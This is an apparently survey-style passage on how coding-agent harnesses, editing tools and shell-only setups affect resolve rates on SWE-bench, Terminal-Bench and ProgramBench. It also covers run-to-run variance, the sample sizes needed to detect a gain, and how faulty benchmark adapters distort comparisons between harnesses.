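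### Does more reliable editing resolve more tasks?

*SWE-Edit* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) measured edit success and resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified. The baseline used Anthropic's string-replacement tool. In the new design, the main model describes a change in ordinary language and a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, makes the edit. GPT-5-mini also reads files for the main model and returns only the relevant parts. GPT-5 ran on all 500 tasks three times, and the other models ran on the first 100 tasks twice.

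| Main model | Edits without format errors | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.4% → 96.9% | 69.9% → 72.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 75.6% → 93.9% | 56.7% → 59.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 82.0% → 94.8% | 58.8% → 62.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 79.6% → 95.9% | 63.3% → 64.9% |

For the three models that made the most format errors, edit success rose by 13 to 18 points, but the resolve rate rose by only 2 to 4. On 100 tasks, a gain that small could be chance for any one model, though the resolve rate rose for all four. The new design also changed how the models read files, so the gain can't all be attributed to the editor. With GPT-5, replacing only the editing part raised the resolve rate by 1.4 points.

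The gap between the two columns makes sense because a failed edit usually forces a retry but doesn't make the agent fail the task. GLM-4.7 resolved 63.3% of its tasks even though about a fifth of its edits failed. The gains are close to the four points estimated above for GPT-4 Turbo, which used a different edit command two years earlier. Replacing GPT-5-mini with the full GPT-5 as the editor multiplied the editor's cost by 5.8 but added only 0.4 points, so by then the ability to carry out a clearly described edit no longer limited the agent.

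Some newer models hardly need help with editing. In a customer testimonial reported by InfoQ (2025), the president of the coding platform Replit said that errors on its internal editing benchmark fell from 9% with Claude Sonnet 4 to 0% with Sonnet 4.5. A testimonial is weaker evidence than a study, but the 2026 results also suggest that some newer models need little help. Kimi K3 had no edit command when it achieved its near-perfect score on SWE-Bench Pro V2. It made all its changes through the shell, a method with which GPT-4 Turbo had often failed.

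## Later harnesses and the shrinking gain for stronger models

SWE-agent lets the model choose every step but gives it a special set of commands. Some later harnesses left most decisions to the program, while others gave the model little more than a shell.

### Who decides the next step

*AutoCodeRover* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) lets the model search a codebase by its structure instead of its text. The harness parses the Python files, so the model can request a class or method by name. `search_class` returns a class outline with method headers, and `search_method_in_class` returns the full code of one method. In the sympy task where GPT-4 Turbo scrolled through the class `Derivative` until its budget ran out, `search_class` would have listed the methods in one step.

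The model chooses what to search for, but the harness controls the stages. In each round the model can request several searches at once, and the harness then prompts it to judge whether it has enough information. Once it does, a second agent, running on the same model, writes the patch. This agent gets up to three tries if the patch doesn't apply or contains a syntax error.

One Django issue was a request for a form field, `ModelChoiceField`, to show the invalid value in its error message. GPT-4 searched for that class and a similar one that already did this. The outline showed two methods not mentioned in the issue, `to_python` and `validate`. GPT-4 requested both, saw that `to_python` raised the error, and stopped searching. The second agent then added the value to the message, and the patch passed the tests.

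With GPT-4, AutoCodeRover resolved 57 tasks on SWE-bench Lite, compared with 54 in SWE-agent's published results. On the full benchmark, the counts were 285 and 286. AutoCodeRover cost $0.43 per Lite task, compared with $2.51 for SWE-agent. Only 31 Lite tasks appeared in both resolved sets. AutoCodeRover missed 23 that SWE-agent resolved, mainly because GPT-4 called search commands that didn't exist, such as `search_file`, and sometimes couldn't find a valid one after the error message.

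Agentless removes the model's choice of steps altogether. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, put every issue through the same sequence:

1. To locate the bug, the model reads the project's folder tree and names suspicious files, and a similarity search suggests others. The model then gets an outline of the top three files, picks the relevant classes and functions, reads their code and picks the places to edit.
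2. To repair it, the harness samples four sets of edit locations and has the model write ten patches for each, which makes 40 patches.
3. To validate the patches, the harness runs the project's existing tests and a new test, written by the model, that should reproduce the bug. Among the patches that do best, it submits the one that occurs most often.

With GPT-4o, Agentless resolved 32.0% of Lite at $0.70 per task, while SWE-agent resolved 18.3% at $2.53. Agentless takes the model through a fixed sequence of steps, so the model has no commands to misuse and can't get stuck in a loop. But Agentless also had 40 patches to select from, so the result doesn't show that a fixed sequence beats an agent with the same number of tries. The selection was rough, since the model wrote a test that reproduced the bug in 213 of the 300 tasks, but the human fix passed only 94 of those tests.

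OpenHands, formerly OpenDevin, instead gives the model a much larger set of actions, though the model still picks each step. *OpenHands* (2024) presents a community platform with more than ten agents, including a generalist that can hand subtasks to specialists in areas such as web browsing and code editing. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes its library of ready-made functions, which cover file editing, code search and reading PDFs. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenHands resolved 11 more Lite tasks than SWE-agent in the published results that Xia and colleagues collected, a difference that could be due to chance.

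Members of the SWE-agent team released mini-SWE-agent in 2025. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, describe it as a scaffold of about 100 lines with no planning stage and no special interface for tool calls. It runs shell commands and leaves everything else to the model.

| Harness | Who chooses the next step | Model and benchmark | Resolved | SWE-agent, same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
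| AutoCodeRover | The model chooses searches, the program sets the stages | GPT-4, Lite | 19.0% | 18.0% |
| Agentless | The program | GPT-4o, Lite | 32.0% | 18.3% |
| OpenHands | The model, with many tools and specialist agents | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Lite | 26.7% | 23.0% |
| mini-SWE-agent | The model, with only a shell | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Verified | 52.8% | 62.4% |

These are historical results, and the models and task sets differ between rows. In the last row, SWE-agent's special commands still appear to add almost ten points over a plain shell, compared with seven for GPT-4 Turbo on Lite in 2024, but that advantage soon shrank.

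### The shrinking gain on issue repair

In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared SWE-bench Verified leaderboard entries that used the same model in different harnesses. They calculated how many points each richer harness added over the mini-SWE-agent baseline.

| Harness | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, resolve rate | 52.8% | 64.9% | 67.6% |
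| SWE-agent, points added | 9.6 | 4.1 | – |
| OpenHands, points added | 13.6 | 5.5 | – |
| Entry listed as "Tools", points added | 10.4 | 7.5 | 5.6 |

The gain fell by more than half for SWE-agent and OpenHands between two successive models, and by less for the third harness. But these results come from leaderboard submissions, so the harness versions and settings may also have changed between entries.

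The researchers therefore ran their own comparison on 300 tasks chosen at random from the 731 original SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Five Qwen models and five DeepSeek models, ranked by an independent coding index, attempted the same tasks in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding product with a richer set of tools. Each run had a limit of 250 steps.

OpenCode's lead narrowed from 6.0 points (18 tasks) with Qwen3-Max, the weakest Qwen model, to 2.7 points (8 tasks) with Qwen3.7-Max, the strongest. A score near 34% on 300 tasks has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so this narrowing would be weak evidence without the similar pattern on Verified. In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.7-Max came within three points of its OpenCode score with half as many input tokens, about 770,000 per task instead of 1.5 million.

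Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent was largest for those of middling ability. It hardly helped DeepSeek-R1, the weakest model, and led by only 34.3% to 33.7% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability to use a complex harness, and that a very capable model no longer needs one for this kind of task. The logs fit the first part of this explanation. DeepSeek-R1 averaged only nine steps in OpenCode, half as many as in mini-SWE-agent, while DeepSeek-V3's steps rose from 16 to 36.

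### Larger tasks still reward a richer harness

In ProgramBench, an agent gets a working program it can run and must write a new one that behaves the same way. A task's score is the share of tests that the new program passes. The new program can be tens of thousands of lines long, whereas most SWE-bench repairs touch a few functions.

When Hu and colleagues repeated their comparison on 70 ProgramBench tasks, only the newest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better with OpenCode. The pattern was similar on GitTaskBench, where the agent uses existing repositories to solve practical problems. The benefit from OpenCode first appeared with Qwen3.6-Max in the Qwen family and V3.1 in the DeepSeek family. So on these tasks stronger models gained more from a rich harness, the reverse of the trend on issue repair.

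To find out which parts helped, the researchers added them to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and ran all 200 ProgramBench tasks. The two models' baseline scores were 42.9 and 45.1 points.

| Change to mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Structured file tools | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Subagents designed for the task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Context compression | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All components combined | +7.4 | +6.2 |
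| OpenCode instead | +8.8 | +7.3 |
| Claude Code instead | +9.5 | +7.6 |

Planning lists gave small gains, while subagents with general roles, such as architecture design or defect repair, lowered the score. The file tools read, write, edit and find files, much like SWE-agent's commands. Adding them also switched the model from plain shell text to its built-in format for tool calls, so the gain isn't purely due to the commands.

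Context compression replaced old output with short previews and, if that wasn't enough, with summaries. It cut input tokens by 54% for Qwen3.7-Max and 77% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the agents also stopped much sooner, with Qwen's average falling from 104 steps to 62. On SWE-bench, trimming the history had mostly saved money without much effect on the score. In ProgramBench, an agent may need a detail of the original program's behavior many steps after observing it, so losing old output does more harm.

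The subagents designed for the task analyze the original program's behavior, compare the two programs' outputs and review the final submission. They improved the agent's investigation. When rebuilding jq, a tool for processing structured data, the agent ran the original program 133 times with the plain harness and passed 24.7% of the tests. With the full harness, it ran the program 43 times and passed 68.2%. For the calendar program calcurse, the agent ran the original three times with the plain harness and 45 times with the full one, and its score rose from 61.7% to 75.2%. A subagent for comparing two programs suits ProgramBench, though, and there is no reason to expect it to help as much on a bug report.

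Harness gains also persist on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks such as building software and configuring systems. In *MemoHarness* (2026), a program searched for a better harness using GPT-5.3-Codex, then applied the result to six other models. All seven models improved, by an average of 9.8 points. The gains did not shrink steadily with ability on these tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest starting score but gained 8.4 points, more than GPT-4.1 (3.8) and less than GLM-5 (23.3).

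Some of these gains come from fitting the harness to one setup. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a harness developed automatically on Terminal-Bench 2 with GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort. The harness added 7.3 points at that setting but only 2.3 points, or two of the 89 tasks, at both medium and extra-high effort. *TransHarness* (2026) used a fairer test by developing its harness on separate tasks. Its best DeepSeek configuration scored 95.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but the 95% confidence interval for the harness's contribution ranges from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 12.4.

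A rich tool set doesn't help with every larger job either. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compared interfaces on office-style tasks from a software company and other businesses. Agents with a shell outscored agents that had only specialized tools, and adding those tools to the shell didn't detectably improve scores.

### Eight tools or only a shell

Comparing whole harnesses can't show whether a capable model needs special commands, because harnesses also differ in prompts, history rules and limits. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept those parts fixed and changed only the set of actions available to the model. One version had eight working tools: commands to read, write, edit, list, find and search files, a web reader and a shell. The other had only the shell. Both used a 128,000-token context window.

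They tested three sizes of Nemotron-3, an open-weight family, and Mistral-Medium-3.5, a model from another company.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, eight tools → shell | Terminal-Bench 2.1, eight tools → shell |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% → 10.2% | 13.5% → 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% → 42.4% | 28.1% → 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% → 69.4% | 44.9% → 50.6% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% → 45.4% | 37.1% → 43.8% |

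Within the Nemotron family, the extra tools helped less as models got larger, and they slightly hurt the largest model. Without them, that model wrote denser shell commands, each replacing several tool calls, and its cost on SWE-bench Verified dropped from $2.33 to $1.11 per task. The 3.6-point improvement on the 500 Verified tasks was statistically significant, but the 5.6-point improvement on Terminal-Bench was not.

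The smallest model often failed before its shell skills could affect the result. It kept calling tools that the shell-only version lacked, and 66% of its Terminal-Bench runs ended that way. GPT-4 had made the same kind of mistake in AutoCodeRover when it called `search_file`. A harness that returned an error and let the model try again might have lost fewer runs.

Mistral doesn't fit the pattern of stronger models needing fewer tools. With eight tools it scored slightly higher on Verified than the largest Nemotron model, but with only a shell it lost 23 points. It edited no files in 32.8% of the shell-only runs, compared with 1.2% of runs with all the tools. It could use a shell, since its Terminal-Bench score rose, although that change was not statistically significant. It seems to have lacked the habit of reading and editing a codebase through a shell. An evaluator therefore can't infer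 from a model's overall ability whether it can do without special tools for a given job.

Besides having fewer commands, the shell-only version lacks the file tools' automatic check of Python code after an edit and their refusal to overwrite a file the agent hasn't read. This makes the largest Nemotron model's result more striking, because the model did better without the kind of syntax check that may have helped GPT-4 Turbo.

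### Why did the gain shrink?

The simplest explanation is that a model near the maximum score has little left to gain. This certainly applies to SWE-Bench Pro V2, where Kimi K3 scores 97.5% in mini-SWE-agent, so a better harness could add at most 2.5 points. It is less convincing for the models Hu and colleagues studied, because the gains from OpenHands and SWE-agent shrank faster than the room for improvement. OpenHands' net gain equaled 29% of the tasks mini-SWE-agent left unresolved with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 16% with Claude 4 Sonnet. For SWE-agent, the share fell from 20% to 12%. The share for the "Tools" entry stayed at about 22% for both Sonnet models, which is consistent with the explanation.

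DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a better counterexample. It resolved only about 34% of the tasks with either harness, and the two scores differed by 0.6 points. Even if 30% of the tasks were broken, as OpenAI estimated, one harness had plenty of room to do better than the other. The remaining tasks must have been hard for some reason that OpenCode's tools didn't address.

Larger context windows explain part of the change, because they reduce the need to shorten the history. Fan and colleagues compared four methods of shortening the history with leaving it intact. On Verified, the average benefit of shortening across models was 35.7 points with a 32,000-token window, 15.9 with 64,000, 5.5 with 96,000 and 2.7 with 128,000. Without shortening, 78.7% of runs overflowed the smallest window, but only 8.7% overflowed the largest. This agrees with Lewis's finding that a harness designed for small windows lost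 its advantage in a large one. But window size can't explain the differences between eight tools and a shell, because every model in that comparison had a 128,000-token window.

Better command-line skill fits the Nemotron results more directly. Hu and colleagues measured the gain against mini-SWE-agent, which works entirely through a shell. A model that gets better at using a shell therefore scores higher with this baseline, which leaves less for the other harness to add. *Is Bash All You Need?* notes that developers now train frontier models to use bash, the standard Linux shell, as a native way of acting, so command-line skill comes partly from training on agent work.

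Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, train a model on repository tasks in a harness. A program rewards runs that pass the tests, and the method also gives credit for individual steps. Suppose a task has one relevant file and one failing test. A search that reveals the file's path earns 0.01, opening the file earns another 0.04, and an edit that makes the test pass earns 0.2. A tool call in the wrong format loses 0.25. The reward for the final result ranges from −1 to 1, so it can still outweigh all of these. In 2024, SWE-agent used search commands and error messages to help models with the same steps, whereas this method trains the model to do them well. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, describe how planning, tool use and error recovery are moving into model weights more broadly, though they don't expect the harness to disappear.

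### What models learn from a particular harness

If a model learns to use a particular interface during training, it should do best with similar interfaces. The editing tools that models use in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) suggest that this already happens. The harness includes fifteen tools, but a model typically uses only a shell and an editor. Anthropic and Qwen models tend to edit by string replacement, while GPT models tend to use OpenAI's patch format.

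Thangarajah and colleagues tested this idea with open-weight models that other groups had tuned for software engineering. They compared four tuned models with the two untuned models they were built from, on SWE-bench Verified with at most 100 turns. Nebius and the SWE-Lego team had collected their training trajectories in OpenHands, and the other two groups had used different methods.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
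|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untuned | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, untuned | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

Nebius scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. Some of that drop could come from different settings, because the OpenHands scores for all four tuned models are published results, while the researchers produced the other scores themselves. But Nebius also scored 25.6 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in Claude Code, and the researchers ran both. SWE-Lego scored 8.4% in OpenCode because OpenCode couldn't parse the format of the model's tool calls, so most runs contained no usable action.

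Untuned Qwen3-32B already falls from 29.0% in OpenHands to 8.0% in mini-SWE-agent, a loss of almost three quarters of its score. The researchers conclude that tuning causes the differences between harnesses because the untuned models' scores vary by fewer points, but this loss shows that their conclusion is too strong. Comparing each tuned model with its untuned version in the same harness is more informative. Tuning added 24.5 points to Nebius in OpenHands, 19.2 in Claude Code, 8.2 in OpenCode and 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent, so most of what it learned helped only in some harnesses. SWE-Lego gained 23.6 points in OpenHands and 29.6 in mini-SWE-agent, even though its training used no trajectories from mini-SWE-agent, so some of its skills evidently carried over.

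A smaller experiment in the same study separates the two more cleanly. Thangarajah and colleagues tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful Claude Code trajectories. Its score rose 10.0 points in Claude Code, from 42.8% to 52.8%, but only 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. They present this as evidence of a planning skill that transfers between harnesses. The gains outside Claude Code were positive but less than half as large, and a 1.6-point gain on 500 tasks could be chance.

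*CoTrace* (2026) found an even larger loss. Two trained versions of a model had gained 10 and 12 tasks on the Tmax benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, in a baseline harness, the untrained model solved an average of 18.7 of 89 tasks. One trained version averaged 18.3, and the other solved about one task more than the untrained model. The tasks changed along with the harness, so the harness may not have caused the whole loss.

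Training in one harness can therefore make a model more dependent on that harness, which is the opposite of the narrowing on Verified. Three of the four tuned models had a wider gap between OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent than their untuned versions. Training can reduce that gap only if it teaches skills that also work in a plain shell, as SWE-Lego's did. Hu and colleagues don't know how Anthropic, Qwen or DeepSeek trained their models, so they can't say how much of the narrowing comes from this kind of training.

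They do suggest that developers train specifically on issue repair because SWE-bench is popular. That would help explain why OpenCode's lead shrank there but not in ProgramBench. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) found that tuning models on repair tasks improved their repairs but didn't consistently improve their other coding work. So a model could fix a reported bug with only a shell but still need better tools to rebuild a program like jq.

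## Separating a harness effect from chance, faulty connections and leaked answers

Many of the comparisons that show the harness gain shrinking use one run per harness. Two single-run scores for the same model can differ even if neither interface is better. One run may have been lucky, a setup fault may have lowered one harness's score, or one agent may have found the published answer.

### How far an unchanged agent's score moves

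In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the same agents repeatedly to measure the role of chance. They paired three open-weight models with two harnesses at two temperature settings, which control how randomly a model picks its next token. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

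At temperature zero a model always picks its most likely token, so repeated runs should be identical. Yet Qwen3-32B's score still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% in the R2E-Gym harness. The servers that run these models introduce tiny rounding differences, which occasionally change which token is most likely. In two runs on a Django task, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens and then diverged. One run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and searched a single file whose path the model had assumed. The other continued with "Let me check the Django source code" and searched a whole directory. The first run ended with a new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and the second resolved the task.

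The range over ten runs overstates the gap to expect between two. The standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points, so two single runs of one agent would differ by about 1.7 points on average, and by more than 4 points about one time in twenty. To detect a true gain of δ points when the standard deviation is σ, an evaluator needs roughly this many runs of each agent:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

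The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain. With σ at 1.5, detecting a two-point gain takes 9 runs of each agent and detecting a one-point gain takes 36, as Bjarnason and colleagues also report. Nine runs of Verified require 4,500 attempts per agent, which helps explain why most papers report a single run.

Results on single tasks vary much more between runs than the total score does. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B tuned for coding, resolved 34.4% of the tasks in an average R2E-Gym run. Given five attempts at each task, it would resolve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. In 2024, Yang and colleagues found that six unchanged runs of SWE-agent on SWE-bench Lite scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, yet the agent resolved 32.7% of the tasks in at least one of them. *WatchPoint* (2026) reports that 11.5% and 12.7% of web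 development tasks switched between pass and fail in two pairs of equivalent runs at temperature zero.

The repeated runs also show one harness difference that is much too large to be due to chance. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in nano-agent, a minimal harness that Bjarnason and colleagues wrote themselves, and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. Its worst nano-agent run scored almost 25 points above its best R2E-Gym run. Repeating the runs shows that the gap is real, but not whether R2E-Gym has a worse interface, suits this model badly or has a fault in its setup.

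### Harness swaps compared with reruns

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested whether changing the harness alters results more than running the same harness again. They used Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, each nearly as shipped. Seven models attempted the 45 hardest Verified tasks, those rated as taking a person an hour or more. Four also attempted 445 of the remaining tasks. The agents had no internet access.

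The table gives the number of hard tasks passed in each run, out of 45 unless it states otherwise.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 of 44 | 17, 18 | 19 of 43, 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
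| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |

Each harness scored highest with some models. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent led OpenCode by five tasks in the first run, but in the second run all three harnesses passed 24 tasks. The harnesses' average scores over the seven models differed by no more than 1.5 points, and chance could explain all the differences.

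Liu and Han then counted flips, meaning tasks that passed in one run and failed in another. On the hard tasks, rerunning and changing the harness each flipped a median of 13% of outcomes. Changing the model but keeping the harness flipped 26%. On the larger set, where DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran twice in every harness, rerunning flipped 6 to 8% of the tasks and changing the harness flipped 7 to 8%.

Equal flip rates don't rule out a harness effect, because they don't show which harness won each task. If two harnesses disagree on six tasks and each wins three, their scores are equal, but if one wins all six, it leads by 13 percentage points on a set of 45. Liu and Han therefore used the two Qwen models to check whether a harness won the same tasks again. In 12 cases, two harnesses disagreed on a task in both runs. The same harness won both times in 5 of these cases, and the winner changed in the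 other 7, which is about what chance would produce. The source files that agents changed also overlapped about as much after a harness swap as after a rerun. Liu and Han measured this overlap by dividing the number of files that two attempts both changed by the number that either changed. The ratio averaged 0.80 for a rerun, 0.79 for a harness swap and 0.74 for a model swap.

The flip rate also determines how small an effect a test can detect. If flips are independent and equally likely in both directions, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about √(f/N), where f is the flip rate and N is the number of tasks. With a 13% flip rate, this is 5.4 points on 45 tasks and 1.7 points on 445. By Liu and Han's more exact calculation, one run per harness on the hard set would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. The larger set would detect a 5-point difference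 four times in five, so its results are stronger evidence.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6% | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 79.3% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9%, 84.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.4% | 93.1% | 95.1% |

Averaged over the four models, Claude Code resolved 0.2 points more than mini-SWE-agent, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Claude Code has file tools, long instructions and automatic shortening of the history, while mini-SWE-agent has only a shell. In 2024, a special interface added seven points over a shell for GPT-4 Turbo. Individual models could still gain or lose a little in Claude Code. Claude Opus 5.5 did about two points better there and the two Qwen models did slightly worse, but none of these gaps was clearly more than chance.

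The DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash row shows how a single run can mislead. In the first round, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent fell 3.4 points behind OpenCode, and the gap was statistically significant even after a correction for multiple tests. A team that ran only the second round could have reported a harness effect in good faith, but over both rounds the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

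The same model also ran twice in each harness on two other kinds of work. On 400 spreadsheet-editing tasks, the results ruled out a difference of more than 2 points between any two harnesses. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code scored highest in the first run and lowest in the second.

### Effects that depend on the model

OpenCode was a clear exception on the larger set, where its resolve rate with Qwen3.8-27B was 8 to 9 points lower than those of the other two harnesses. Much of the loss seems to come from OpenCode's limit of 32,000 tokens per response. It often cut the model off in the middle of its reasoning and didn't prompt it to continue. This ended 34 attempts, and 33 of them failed. In 32 of the 34, the model hadn't yet changed any file. Claude Code's limit interrupted 52 attempts, but Claude Code prompted the model to continue, and only one of them ended at the limit.

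If the 34 attempts had passed at the 76% rate of OpenCode's other attempts, its score would have risen by five to six points. That estimate is probably too high, since a model is more likely to overrun on a hard task. Liu and Han also tested the explanation directly by raising the limit to 131,000 tokens on 73 affected tasks. The number of successful attempts rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, but a gain that large could still be chance (p = 0.076). On 41 of the affected tasks, they gave OpenCode the prompt that Claude Code uses to make a model continue. Six tasks improved and two got worse, which is too small a difference to be strong evidence. OpenCode's deficit is well established, but its cause is only probable. If this explanation is right, the deficit comes mostly from how the harness handles a limit, rather than from OpenCode's commands and observations.

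With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode was ahead instead. It passed 27 hard tasks in each run, while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20. That lead of 14 points (90% interval 7 to 23) was the largest of the 21 differences between harnesses on the hard set, so luck has probably inflated it. On the larger set, OpenCode led by only 1.8 points. Still, the gaps between OpenCode and the other harnesses varied across the seven models by more than chance would easily explain, so a result from one model does not reliably predict the result for another.

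A separate test removed tools from Claude Code while it ran Claude Opus 5. With the unmodified harness, the model passed 36, 35 and 35 of the 45 hard tasks in three runs. Without the file-editing tools, it had to edit through the shell, and it passed 36 and 37 in two runs. It passed 34 without the shell, and also 34 with a Claude Code release from a year earlier. These results agree with the finding that the largest Nemotron model needed no special file tools, but 45 tasks would reveal only a large loss. The result without the shell is the most surprising, because the model couldn't run any code to test its repairs. It may have remembered some of the fixes from training.

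### How much of the variation the harness explains

Dan and colleagues approached the question by dividing the variation in results among its sources. They ran GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, all open-weight models, on the 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2. Each model attempted every task once in mini-SWE-agent, once in OpenCode and once in Pi, another harness with structured file tools. If a resolved task counts as 1 and a failed one as 0, each result is a sum:

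outcome = overall average + task + model + harness + model × harness + residual

Every term after the average is a deviation from it. The table shows how much of the total variance each one accounts for.

| Term | What it captures | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Some tasks are harder than others | 31.7% |
| Model | Some models do better across all tasks and harnesses | 2.65% |
| Harness | Some harnesses do better across all tasks and models | 0.29% |
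| Model × harness | A model does unusually well or badly in one harness | 0.36% |
| Residual | Everything else | 65.0% |

Single pass/fail results vary so much that even an important harness effect can account for a tiny share of their variance. If one harness resolved 45% of the tasks and another 55%, the choice of harness would account for only 1% of the variance, despite the large gap. In the Pro V2 results, the harness accounts for 0.29% of the variance, while the average scores in Pi (92.2%) and OpenCode (95.2%) differ by three points.

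The three models also scored close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a harness to change the result. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored between 96.0% and 97.7% in almost every harness, and their best and worst harnesses differed by only 0.9 and 1.7 points respectively. Inkling, which was further from the maximum, varied by 7.5 points. It resolved 91.6% of tasks in OpenCode, 89.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 84.1% in Pi. It resolved 66 tasks in OpenCode that it missed in Pi, and 18 in Pi that it missed in OpenCode, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap was wider on the 51 tasks that Dan and colleagues class as hard, where Inkling resolved 32 in OpenCode and 21 in Pi. Averaging Inkling with two nearly perfect models therefore hides a harness effect larger than many published gains.

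Each combination was attempted only once, so the analysis can't separate the part of the 65% residual due to chance from the part due to stable patterns, such as a certain task suiting a certain model. Liu and Han cite work by Srinivasan in which such matches between agent and task explained 7 to 23% of the variance. Repeated runs of each combination would have shown how much of the residual was chance.

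### Faulty connections and unequal machines

A general-purpose agent needs extra code, called an adapter, before it can be tested on a coding benchmark. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how much the adapter matters for one such agent, OpenClaw. Their benchmark has 350 GitHub issues in eight language groups. With a minimal adapter, the model had to write out its patch as text, while with the full adapter it edited the files and the benchmark's software generated the patch from its changes.

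OpenClaw with GLM 5.1 resolved 19.3% of the tasks with the minimal adapter and 71.2% with the full one, averaged over three runs. An earlier version of the paper gave 19.1% and 73.4%. Most of the gap came from malformed patches. With the minimal adapter, the model wrote out its patches itself, and the grader could not apply 69.1% of them, compared with under 1.5% of those from the full adapter. Of the minimal adapter's patches that did apply, about 62% resolved their tasks. If nearly all its patches had applied, and the additional ones had succeeded at the same rate, it would have resolved about 61% of the tasks, which would close 42 points of the 52-point gap.

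Whether this counts as an interface effect depends partly on the definition. The editing experiments showed that making a model type out a diff is a poor interface, and this is a very large example of that problem. But the 19.3% score is weak evidence of how well OpenClaw's own tools suit coding. Comparing it with another harness's score would mainly compare their adapters.

Zheng and colleagues then gave seven harnesses full adapters, the same task prompt and the same time limit, and ran each three times with three models. The best and worst harnesses were still 10.2 points apart with GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and 24.3 points apart with Qwen 3.6-flash. Hermes Agent had the highest average with every model and GenericAgent the lowest, whereas Liu and Han found no consistent leader.

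The two results are compatible because the studies chose different harnesses. Liu and Han compared three established coding harnesses, whereas the other study's seven included GenericAgent, which is designed to use few tokens. Its runs cost between a fifth and two fifths as much as Hermes Agent's. Hermes Agent and OpenClaw differed by only 1.9 points with each model. A developer can evidently build a harness that does clearly worse, even if several good ones perform about equally.

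Meta-Harness, one of the seven, also shows how tuning can produce a misleading gain. It started from GenericAgent and improved itself using feedback from the same tasks it was later tested on. It scored 2.8 to 6.6 points above GenericAgent, but Zheng and colleagues warn that this is not a fair comparison, because the other harnesses were not tuned on those tasks.

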